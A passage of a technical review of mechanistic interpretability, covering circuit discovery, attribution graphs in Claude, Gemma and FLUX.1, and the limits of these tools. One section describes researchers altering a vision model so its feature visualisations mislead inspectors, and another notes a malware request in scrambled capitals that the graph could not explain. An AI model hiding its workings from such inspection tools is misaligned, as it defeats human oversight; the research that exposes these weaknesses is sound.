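The table also allows a rough test of whether the circuit reproduces the model's errors. On ImageNet-A, the full model is wrong on 93% of the photographs and the certified circuit on only 6%, so the circuit can reproduce at most 6 of every 93 model errors, or about 6%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it can reproduce at most 5 of every 22, or 23%. The circuit may well show how the model could recognise a crocodile, but it leaves out nearly everything that causes the model to miss one.

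Abstention probably makes this worse. In the earlier example, only some freight cars have graffiti, so a graffiti neuron might enter the circuit when the random sample contains several painted cars and drop out when it contains few. The method would then abstain on that neuron, and the certified circuit would omit the cause of the mistakes on painted walls. Anani and colleagues count the removal of such cues as an advantage. It is an advantage for describing the concept "freight car", but a faithful description of the model would have to include the cues. The neurons on which the method abstains could therefore be a good place to look for shortcuts.

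Forty runs of the method with different random deletions agreed closely, with an average overlap of 0.973, measured by the same formula as the Jaccard index. This isn't comparable with the 0.6 to 0.8 for Vi-CD, because all 40 runs started from the same photographs, whereas each Vi-CD run used a new sample.

Certification adds little computing time to this simple search, which takes 2.4 seconds per class instead of one, because the program scores each photograph once and reuses the scores in all 1,000 runs. Vi-CD would have to start again for each run, because it tests each connection in a network it has already partly pruned. Deletion would leave about 51 of its 128 photographs in each run, and 1,000 runs would take over 100 million passes through the model for one class.

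### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even a perfectly stable search may return only one of many circuits that fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to examine every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

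Researchers tested each possible circuit in a network that computes XOR by removing everything else, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps. For example, one can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". On average, about 536 interpretations per circuit were consistent with its neurons' activity, for a total of over 45,000.

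Many of the 85 circuits probably differ very little, since adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. The number of explanations also grew with the size of the network, from a median of 38 with two neurons in the hidden layers to 910,000 with five. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

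One of several replies Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. This is a good reply for much of debugging. If two circuits both include the graffiti feature and predict that removing it will correct the model's mistakes on the painted walls, the engineer doesn't need to choose between them. If they predict different results, the engineer can make the edit and see which circuit was right.

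Another response is to set stricter criteria for circuits, such as requiring a causal reason for everything a circuit leaves out. The simplest criterion, choosing the smallest circuit, did not single out one explanation in these experiments. The error test would be another criterion, because it rules out circuits that fit only the model's correct answers.

The problem may be less severe in large models trained on many tasks. When the researchers trained the small networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four. A network that computes more functions has less spare capacity for alternative circuits. Nobody has shown that the same happens in a vision transformer, where trying every circuit is impossible.

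### When the picture of a feature misleads

Researchers often name the parts of a circuit by looking at feature visualisations, which are images generated to excite a neuron. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that these images can be unrelated to how the neuron responds to photographs.

Researchers altered InceptionV1 so that visualising a neuron gives a misleading picture of what it responds to in photographs. They added a small network that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that feature visualisation produces. One altered neuron still responds to feathers in photographs, but it responds to doughnuts in artificial images. Visualising the neuron therefore produces a doughnut, although it does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. When the researchers scrambled the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way, the model's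 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

An ordinary model contains no such trick, so they also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated an image for each class and compared the activity it caused in every layer with the activity caused by real photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the network, the activity from a generated cat image resembled the activity from cat photographs about as much as the activity from photographs of other things did. The similarity increased only in the last third. The generated image therefore activates the "cat" output largely through a different route than photographs do.

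The test covers only images generated for the final classes, so it doesn't directly discredit the pictures of curve detectors. Photographs, drawn curves and the weights also supported those. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a generated image to work out how a circuit leads to a class.

There is also a mathematical reason to be cautious about visualisations. They show where a neuron's response is highest, but very little about its response elsewhere. Two neurons could share the same ideal image of a cat, while one of them also responds fairly strongly to car fronts. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, even knowing where a neuron's response is highest and lowest doesn't guarantee a correct guess about whether its response to a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, and many trained neurons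 may be much more predictable. The researchers recommend using visualisations to form ideas about a neuron and other evidence to confirm them.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) respond in *VITAL* with a different way of making the images. They adjust each image until the activity it causes in earlier layers is distributed similarly to that caused by real photographs, rather than maximising the neuron's response. For neurons inside the network, they also weight this activity by its relevance to the neuron, so that grass behind a bird doesn't appear in the image for a beak detector. Participants in a user study found these images easier to understand than those from earlier methods. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the method still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

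These images should do better on the test by Geirhos and colleagues, partly because the method is designed to make the network's internal activity on them resemble its activity on photographs. But for a neuron inside the network, the reference photographs are the ones that activate it most, so the image also leaves out anything missing from those photographs. If a neuron responds to graffiti and occasionally to patterned fabric, but the strongest examples all show graffiti, the image will probably show only graffiti.

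## What carried over to transformers, language models and multimodal models

Most of what researchers learned by reading weights comes from InceptionV1, a convolutional network. Engineers now mostly work with transformers, so the earlier findings help them only if they hold for transformers too. Olah and colleagues claimed in 2020 that analogous features and circuits form across models. Vision transformers are a good test of this claim because they do the same job as InceptionV1 with a very different architecture.

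### Curves and positions in vision transformers

The clearest evidence comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which describes a circuit for a curve feature that runs from colour contrasts to lines to curves, as in InceptionV1. The paper also repeats a test from *Curve Detectors* that measures how strongly each feature responds to curves at different angles. Each curve feature in the transformer's second layer responded to a specific angle, and together they covered the full circle.

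Nothing in the architecture forces this result. Both kinds of network apparently arrive at curves because curves are useful for recognising things in photographs.

The patches do affect the early layers. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners that line up with the patch grid, but doesn't respond when the same corner straddles several patches. A convolutional detector slides across the whole image, so a shift of a few pixels should affect its response much less.

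The transformer also has position detectors, features that respond to a particular place in the image. Together they cover the entire image. In the early layers they respond to a single row, column or patch, but the regions become more diffuse in deeper layers, probably because attention mixes information from different patches.

The hand analyses of InceptionV1 reported no such family of position detectors. A convolutional network needs them less because its feature maps already preserve position, whereas a vision transformer needs features that read the position vectors. Language models also have to track where each token is, and researchers found position detectors in them before finding them in vision transformers.

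These detectors contribute to more complex features, such as one in layer 3 that responds to the left side of an object. Its circuit includes a layer-1 feature for a broad region of the image, which the network builds from sharper position features in layer 0. The circuit also contains an error node, so it only partly explains how the network finds the left side.

### From one image network to one prompt

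In InceptionV1, researchers could name two neurons, read the weight between them, and apply what they learned to every image. This is much harder in a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The model's neurons often have several meanings, so researchers usually take their features from a learned dictionary instead. Attention also moves information between tokens in proportions that change with each prompt, so two features may have a strong connection in one sentence and none in another.

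Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Circuit Tracing* by drawing a separate circuit, called an attribution graph, for each prompt. They also tried to find connections that hold for every prompt, but the raw weights were misleading, as they are in the global circuits of Chen and colleagues. For a feature that promotes the names of games, the list of connections made more sense once they accounted for how often the features fire together. However, this correction can make a connection with a tiny weight look important.

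### How an attribution graph works

The method starts by running the model on a prompt and recording what happens inside. It then builds a copy of the model for that prompt:

1. Replace each MLP with the features of a transcoder.
2. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, to make up the difference.
3. Freeze the attention, so that each head mixes the tokens in the same proportions as it did on this prompt. Freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream too.

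The copy gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error nodes correct it. Without them, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model matched the original's next-token prediction on 50% of prompts, after the easiest ones were excluded.

With attention frozen, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

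edge(s → t) = activation of s × virtual weight(s → t)

The virtual weight measures how much the target's input rises when the source's activation rises by 1. It includes every effect that reaches the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but not effects that pass through other features.

In an invented example, the residual stream has only two dimensions, and the prompt is about the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the token "Dallas", a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and writes in the direction (1, 0.5). At the last token, an attention head gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.5 and otherwise passes on its content unchanged, so each unit of the Dallas feature's activation adds (0.5, 0.25) to the stream there. A Texas feature at the last token reads the stream with weights (2, 4).

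virtual weight = 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2

edge = 4 × 2 = 8

Suppose the Texas feature also receives +1 from a feature for "state" and −2 from an error node. Its total input is 8 + 1 − 2 = 7. If its threshold is 3, it fires with a strength of 7. Without the Dallas edge, the total would be −1 and the feature would stay off. These edges add up exactly to the target's input, whereas the drops found by patching connections one at a time can add up to more than the whole score.

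If another prompt led the head to give "Dallas" an attention weight of only 0.1, the virtual weight would fall to 0.4 and the edge to 1.6. Because attention is frozen, the graph would show the weaker edge but not why the head's attention had changed.

A full graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes may still remain, so a person groups those that play the same role on that prompt into supernodes. For example, three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts can become one supernode if only the word's first letter matters.

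### What a graph can reveal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed the model going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the intermediate step, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

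The graph for an addition problem contains something closer to an algorithm. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that computes its last digit. The second path uses features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

There is a mathematical reason for this intermediate step. Suppose a feature tried to detect "the sum is 5" directly from separate features for the two numbers. Its input for a pair of numbers, f(a, b), would be one amount for a plus another for b, so that

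f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature can detect a sum of 5 only if both terms on the left are positive. But then at least one term on the right must be positive too, and the feature would also fire for a sum of 4 or 6. The network needs another layer of features to avoid this.

When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the approximate size and worked out the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for the 9 in 59 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment confirms that the two paths are largely separate, but the graph doesn't reliably predict the exact answer.

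### A false answer about a familiar name

One of the cases explains a mistake the model made when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it answered that it could not confidently name one.

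Lindsey and colleagues first worked out how the model declines to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. A group of "can't answer" features is on by default in conversations with a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and the model replies with an apology that it has no record of such a person. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

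This suggests that the model named the wrong paper because recognising Karpathy's name weakened its "can't answer" features, even though it couldn't correctly name a paper. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were also active on the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

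Other results fit this explanation less well. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, so the circuit probably contains only part of the mechanism.

Even so, this explanation is useful for debugging. If it is right, false answers should be most common for people whom the model recognises but knows little about, which one could test with a few hundred names. Inhibiting the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model respond with words such as "Hypothetical", so switching them off permanently to prevent false answers would also lose correct ones.

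Lindsey and colleagues chose to publish successful cases, and they estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An engineer who needs to explain one particular error should therefore expect that the method will probably fail.

### Six fingers and a space shuttle

A vision-language model passes an image through an encoder and gives the result to a language model as extra tokens. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied attribution graphs to one such model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. Its encoder cuts an image into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 tokens. The researchers trained a transcoder for every MLP in the language model's 34 layers but none for the encoder, so their graphs begin with the 256 image tokens.

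One graph is for a picture of a hand with six fingers, for which the model outputs the wrong count, "5". In the graph, the image tokens connect to features for the appearance of a hand and for the number five, and these features connect to the answer "5". The researchers found no feature for six, and "6" scored no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 and 1. The model does seem able to represent some counts, because other features respond to groups of three objects.

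Yang and colleagues suggest that either the encoder doesn't represent the sixth finger strongly enough or the language model doesn't use that evidence. The right repair depends on which is true. If the encoder is at fault, suppressing the link from "hand" to "five" might remove the wrong answer but could hardly produce the right one. A linear probe trained to read the number of fingers from the 256 image tokens could help decide. If it read the number correctly, the fault would more likely lie in the language model.

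When a model was shown a picture of Mars, its features for planets unexpectedly activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture showed neither. This could be harmless, or it could lead the model to mention a spacecraft that isn't there. Carter and colleagues turned a similar connection into a prediction when they pasted a baseball beside a whale. Researchers could test this one in much the same way, by asking the model about spacecraft in pictures of planets.

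The researchers also gave the model pictures of Mars and Earth with the words "This is the planet". They suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those they had found for Earth. Later features and the final answer then changed to match Earth.

This is weaker evidence than the swap from Texas to California. Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions in a copy of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, while Lindsey and colleagues intervened in their original model. Yang and colleagues also judged the results qualitatively, by inspecting how the predictions changed. The experiment shows that the features control the copy's answer about one pair of planets. Repeating the swap in the original Gemma on a few hundred pictures and counting the changed answers would show how far the result generalizes.

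The method depends heavily on human experts, who examine the features and group them by hand. This is harder with images than with text, because a list of photographs doesn't show which part of each one activates a feature, while a list of sentences usually shows which word does. The researchers used maps of the encoder's attention to find the relevant part, but the maps sometimes missed it. Adding 30 pictures of sea otters to the examples made the features in a sea otter's graph much easier to interpret. Computing one graph took 20 minutes on a high-end graphics card, but collecting examples for its roughly 1,000 features took 20 hours.

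*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) studies the same model and includes a control that pairs questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with an irrelevant photograph. Removing the image patches that the transcoders ranked highest hardly changed the probability of the answer, whereas doing the same with captions made the relevant word less likely. The features evidently don't attribute every answer to the image.

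They also tried to predict false answers from the shape of the graph, using five measures such as the distance between connected tokens. On 150 answers, a simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.68. Their random classifier scored 0.55 instead of the expected 0.5, which suggests how noisy such a small sample is. The average token distance was 64.5 for false answers and 69.6 for correct ones. Even if this difference holds up, it might come from the kinds of questions the model gets wrong. The graph's shape gives a weak warning of an error but doesn't identify its cause.

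### Circuits in image generators

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and turn it into a picture over several steps. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1 schnell, a transformer that generates an image in four steps. Its first 19 blocks process the text and the image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Because the model's activity changes from step to step, each transcoder also receives the current step as an input.

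The graphs showed the main influence shifting from the text to the image. For 20 features in the image stream, the text accounted for 89.9% of the total edge strength at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none.

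The most useful experiment for debugging examined why the model often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. In the graph, the words "stop sign" activate features associated with red, which outweigh the features for "white". Mazur and colleagues suppressed the image feature for red and three text features that feed it.

The repairs for freight cars and waterbirds did not show whether a graph selects better features than a simpler rule. The researchers tested this here by always suppressing the same red feature and three others, changing only how they chose those three. An annotator judged 240 images per method without knowing which method had produced them. The figures are percentages.

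| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Plus three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Plus three that stand out against a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Plus three that often fire with the red feature | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

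The graph's features led co-activation by 5.4 points in producing the requested colour, but the difference was not statistically significant. They more clearly reduced the number of objects destroyed. This is some of the best evidence so far that tracing connections improves a repair, though the improvement over simply counting which features fire together is modest. The graph's features also failed completely on one prompt, for a blue strawberry, destroying the object in all 30 images. Red may be too much a part of the model's representation of a strawberry to remove separately.

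In two other image generators, features from the graph again produced the requested colour more often than features chosen by co-activation, at 81.9% versus 62.7% in FLUX.1 dev and 65.7% versus 41.4% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A vision-language model judged the images, and the percentages cover only cases where the unmodified model had drawn the wrong colour.

Graphs also contain negative edges. One text feature that fires on the word "dog" inhibits features for cats. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures but produced a cat in only one. When the researchers also inverted the feature that inhibits cats, a cat appeared in 13 of 36, even though they suppressed the dog features less strongly. A search for features that support the current answer would probably have missed the inhibiting feature.

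### Tracing larger models

Since 2025, attribution graphs have spread beyond the team that introduced them. Anthropic released open tools for computing them, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. In February 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the most capable models, reported that Anthropic had used attribution graphs to investigate the model's behaviour before release. The alignment assessment also used other interpretability methods and a wide range of behavioural tests.

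Researchers outside the large companies mostly work with smaller models. *CLT-Forge* trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in 17 hours on eight high-end graphics cards. The team believes this is the first open implementation to reach that size. Storing the model's activations for training would have taken about 20 terabytes without compression. Studies of models with four or eight billion parameters, such as Gemma 3 4B, have used simpler transcoders or the models' own neurons.

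### Which parts of the vision programme survived

The tests carried over best. In 2020, Olah and colleagues set the standard that an explanation should predict what an edit will do. The swap from Texas to California meets that standard. The colour experiment applies it more strictly than most of the early vision work did, using blind judgements and several ways of choosing the features.

Features and circuits remain the basic concepts, but researchers still disagree about what a feature should be made of. Many stopped using neurons because of superposition. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that they did so partly because of an unfair comparison. An MLP computes neuron activations and then mixes them to produce its output. Earlier studies had compared dictionary features with the numbers in that output, each of which blends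 many neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

They tested this on choosing the right verb form, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". With a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful, as good as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. They also found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps in questions like the one about Dallas.

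Vision researchers should probably repeat this comparison. In the residual replacement study, features gave much more faithful circuits than neurons, but the study worked on the residual stream. Its "neurons" were presumably coordinates of the stream, and there is no particular reason to expect those to be meaningful. Neurons inside the MLPs might give more faithful circuits. But a small circuit can still contain neurons with several meanings, so this improvement wouldn't by itself make a repair safer.

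Only the curve circuit has a close match in another model, and that is also a vision model. A looser resemblance is that competing pathways or features inhibit each other. This happens between the pathways for left-facing and right-facing dogs in InceptionV1, between the features for known and unknown names in Claude, and between those for dogs and cats in FLUX.1. But almost any network that has to choose between alternatives would need something similar, so this is weak evidence for universality.

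The manual methods have changed the most. Programs now calculate the connections that Cammarata and Olah read from grids of weights, and people mainly name and group the features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave that job to a language model. Annotating a graph fully can take a researcher one to two hours. Their program sends descriptions of the features to GPT-5 mini, which sorts the features into groups for 5 to 60 cents per graph.

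For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the program found a group of features for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely. The researchers then compared the program's groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. A language model read the description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It chose correctly 66.6% of the time for the human groups and 80.8% of the time for program groups of similar size. This test may favour the program, because people also group features by their role in the graph, which the descriptions leave out.

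The program does not use that role, or each feature's layer and position. On arithmetic problems, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure, such as the separate paths for the size of a sum and its last digit. The team also annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences and had another model pick the ten most interesting. People checked those ten and found two worth reporting. In one of the two, features for rivers were active before the model completed the name "North Fork", although the sentence had not mentioned water.

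## What limits the transfer to larger systems

Researchers can now trace circuits in models with billions of parameters, but nobody understands those models as thoroughly as researchers understand the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Some of the difficulty comes from size alone, and the rest comes from the methods, which leave out part of the computation and usually describe how the model processes a single input.

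### Larger models are not easier to read

Researchers had two reasons to hope that scale would make models easier to interpret. A larger model has more neurons, which reduces the need for superposition. Models trained on more data also tend to make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they use features that people recognise.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether scale makes neurons easier to interpret. They compared nine image models, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that hardly activate it, then judged which of two new photographs activates it more. The team collected over 130,000 answers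 about 767 neurons, and 76,000 answers passed its quality checks.

When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored below InceptionV1.

Even 80% overstates how clear the neurons are, because the two new photographs were among those that activated the neuron most and least in all of ImageNet. The team repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with computer-generated examples it fell almost to chance. People had evidently learned what activates a neuron most, but not how it behaves on more ordinary photographs. This matters for debugging because a neuron that adds a little to the freight-car score on thousands of photographs can cause as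 many errors as one that activates strongly on a few.

These results are about single neurons, which sparse autoencoder features are meant to replace. In the blind ratings for *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, these features scored higher than neurons in every layer, though scores were lowest in the middle layers.

But the raters saw only the images and patches that activate each feature most, which made the test easier. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested units in a language model using both their strongest examples and examples from the whole range of activation. It used an automated measure of how easily one can tell a unit's examples from those of other units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest examples, but clearly worse across the whole range. Learned features therefore seem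 to keep their meaning better than neurons do at ordinary activation strengths, at least for text.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Whatever an autoencoder or transcoder fails to rebuild goes into an error node. In an attribution graph, error nodes have no incoming connections, so the trace stops there.

The table shows the share of the activity's squared size that recent dictionaries leave unexplained. The studies define this measure slightly differently. Mazur and colleagues reported the figures for the two image generators, where the range is across layers.

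| Model | What the features rebuild | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Three vision transformers | Residual stream | Under 15% |
| CLIP, cross-layer transcoders | MLP outputs | About 10% on average |
| FLUX.1 dev | MLP outputs for the image | 4% to 23% |
| FLUX.1 dev | MLP outputs for the text | 0.1% to 2.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | MLP outputs for the image | 1.3% to 6.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | MLP outputs for the text | 0.2% to 3.7% |

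Squaring makes these errors look small. If 15% of the activity's squared size is unexplained, the error is √0.15 ≈ 0.39 times as large as the activity.

Images are harder to reconstruct than text in both generators. Stable Diffusion has smaller image errors than FLUX.1 dev, but it uses 867 to 2,986 active features per image token, compared with 137 to 584 in FLUX.1 dev. Using more active features can nearly always reduce a dictionary's error, but it also gives people more features to interpret.

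The error also varies between inputs, which the average doesn't show. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capital letters. In the attribution graph for this response, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Engineers are especially likely to need an explanation for unusual inputs like this one.

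More suitable training data helps. Yang and colleagues found that transcoders for Gemma 3 4B trained on images and text left less unexplained in every layer than those trained on text alone, although each type was evaluated on the type of data it was trained on.

A small error still doesn't prove that the features work the way the model does. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a much simpler replacement for the MLPs in Gemma 3 4B, which keeps only the most active neurons and corrects their combined output with one learned matrix. It reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately than the transcoders but changed the model's predictions less. Some of what transcoders are trained to reproduce apparently doesn't affect the model's answer.

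Another test measured how each MLP's output shifts when its input changes slightly. In one late layer, the transcoder's shifts scored about 0.3 for similarity to the MLP's, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of shifts and 0 means unrelated patterns. Nearly all of this came from features that were close copies of single neurons, and the remaining features together scored only about 0.05. A graph that runs through those remaining features may wrongly predict what an edit will do, even though the transcoder reproduces the unedited output well.

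In 13 openly available transcoders for language models, such copies typically made up around half of the active features in late layers. They could also be important. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the copies involved in addition cut its accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Some of the other features are useful. A transcoder feature fired on the phrase itself for 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, whereas almost no neuron did. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons with several meanings, while the transcoder had clean features for red that each combined two to four neurons. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself uses such features. Their main results are for transcoders that each imitate one layer, and they ran only preliminary tests of the cross-layer kind used for CLIP.

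### Graphs that outgrow their readers

The number of possible connections rises much faster than the size of the model. A transformer with L layers of H heads has roughly L × H senders and as many receivers, so the number of possible connections grows with L² × H². Żukowska and colleagues gave the heads in each layer a shared input, which reduces this number by about a factor of H. The table shows the exact numbers for the Base vision transformer and for a model with twice as many layers and twice as many heads per layer.

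| | 12 layers of 12 heads | 24 layers of 24 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input for each head | 11,611 | 174,277 |
| Shared input for each layer | 2,041 | 15,025 |

Even with shared inputs, testing each connection on 128 photographs would take about 1.9 million passes through the larger model for one class, and each pass would be slower.

Graphs made of features also grow with the number of tokens. According to Chen and colleagues, studies of language models typically use prompts of 10 to 20 tokens, whereas a Base vision transformer splits a photograph into 196 patches. A token in a language model can usually receive information only from itself and earlier tokens, so a prompt of 15 tokens has 120 possible pairs. In a vision transformer, each patch can receive information from every patch, including itself, which gives 196 × 196 = 38,416 pairs.

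This is why the published feature circuits for vision transformers merge all the tokens. The paper on the residual replacement model argues that merging them loses little information, because neighbouring patches often contain much the same features.

However, averaging loses more than the position of an object. A feature with a strength of 19.6 on one patch and 0 on the rest has the same average, 0.1, as a feature with a strength of 0.1 everywhere. The first might be a small hospital tag on an X-ray and the second a faint tint across the whole image. Adding up the connections between patches can also make opposite effects cancel. If graffiti adds 3 to a "freight car" feature when it is next to wheels and subtracts 3 when it is next to a window, the total connection in a photograph with both would be zero.

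A compromise would be to keep a few groups of tokens separate, such as the object, the background and the class token. The residual replacement study mentions future work on how the class token interacts with other tokens, since the classifier uses that token to make its prediction.

Researchers usually keep language-model graphs manageable by limiting the number of features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) includes only the 7,500 most influential features, then keeps just enough of them to account for 80% of the total influence. Yang and colleagues used the same limits for images but still often found many near-duplicate visual features in a graph.

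### Why a head looks where it looks

Most of these graphs show what information attention moves but don't explain why. Attribution graphs usually hold attention patterns fixed, and the feature circuits for vision transformers reflect these patterns only indirectly.

Attribution graphs sometimes leave out the computation that explains a model's answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where option B was 1945. The graph traced this answer back to the letter B in the question, but it didn't show how the model had picked out 1945 as the right year. That choice had determined where the attention heads attended, which the graph doesn't explain.

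To explain the attention itself, one has to look at how a head calculates it. The head turns each token into a query, which describes what the token is looking for, and a key, which describes what it has to offer. The better a query matches a key, the more attention the first token pays to the second. Queries and keys both come from the residual stream, so one can split the match into contributions from pairs of features:

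match = sum of (query feature × key feature × weight for that pair)

Suppose the class token has a "vehicle" feature with a strength of 2 and an "outdoors" feature with a strength of 1. A patch has "graffiti" at 3 and "wall" at 1. These are invented weights for one head:

| Pair | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and graffiti | 2 × 3 × 0.5 | 3 |
| Vehicle and wall | 2 × 1 × (−0.5) | −1 |
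| Outdoors and graffiti | 1 × 3 × 0 | 0 |
| Outdoors and wall | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **3** |

The head attends to this patch mainly because it has learned to attend to graffiti when the query contains a vehicle feature. An engineer could test this by removing the graffiti feature from the key only, which would change where the head attends but not what it copies from the patch.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced a method of this kind in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* and added its results to attribution graphs. Later work takes different approaches. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built by replacing both the MLPs and the attention of Qwen3 1.7B with interpretable parts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses the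 original model instead of a replacement and looks for the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token.

Some methods can now trace attention, but they are new, and these examples all come from language models. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, which proposes another method, still starts from the premise that researchers lack the tools to explain why a model attends to a given token. Tracing attention will be harder for images because of the number of pairs. The Base vision transformer has 144 heads, and each compares 38,416 pairs of patches. That makes over 5.5 million matches for one photograph, and each match could involve hundreds of pairs of features.

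### From one input to all inputs

An attribution graph for one photograph explains only the model's answer for that photograph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that an attribution graph's error nodes contain corrections for a single input. Both the corrections and the frozen attention would be wrong for a second photograph.

Parts of a graph may still apply more widely. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compared circuits of 100 features per layer for pairs of photographs. Circuits for two photographs of the same class shared more features in the later layers than in the earlier ones, while the overlap for different classes was low in every layer. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because circuits for the same class are traced back from the same class score. But it suggests that the last steps in explaining one photograph of a freight car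 are more likely than the first steps to hold for others.

The global circuits of Chen and colleagues are the most direct attempt at a general rule. But they weight each connection by how often its two features are active together, which removes some real connections along with the accidental ones. If a "dog" feature always suppresses a "cat" feature, the two are never active together, so their connection gets a weight of 0 however strong it is, and the global circuit would miss the rule that a dog rules out a cat.

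The problem is much worse for agents, which work through a task in many steps. An attribution graph explains one token of output and treats all the earlier text as given, including what the agent wrote. If an agent deletes the wrong file because of a mistaken note it made 200 steps earlier, the graph for the deletion can lead back to the note, but explaining the note takes another graph. Tracing every token is impractical. At the 20 minutes per graph that Yang and colleagues needed, tracing an agent that writes 50,000 tokens would take 694 days of computing, plus the time people need to read the graphs.

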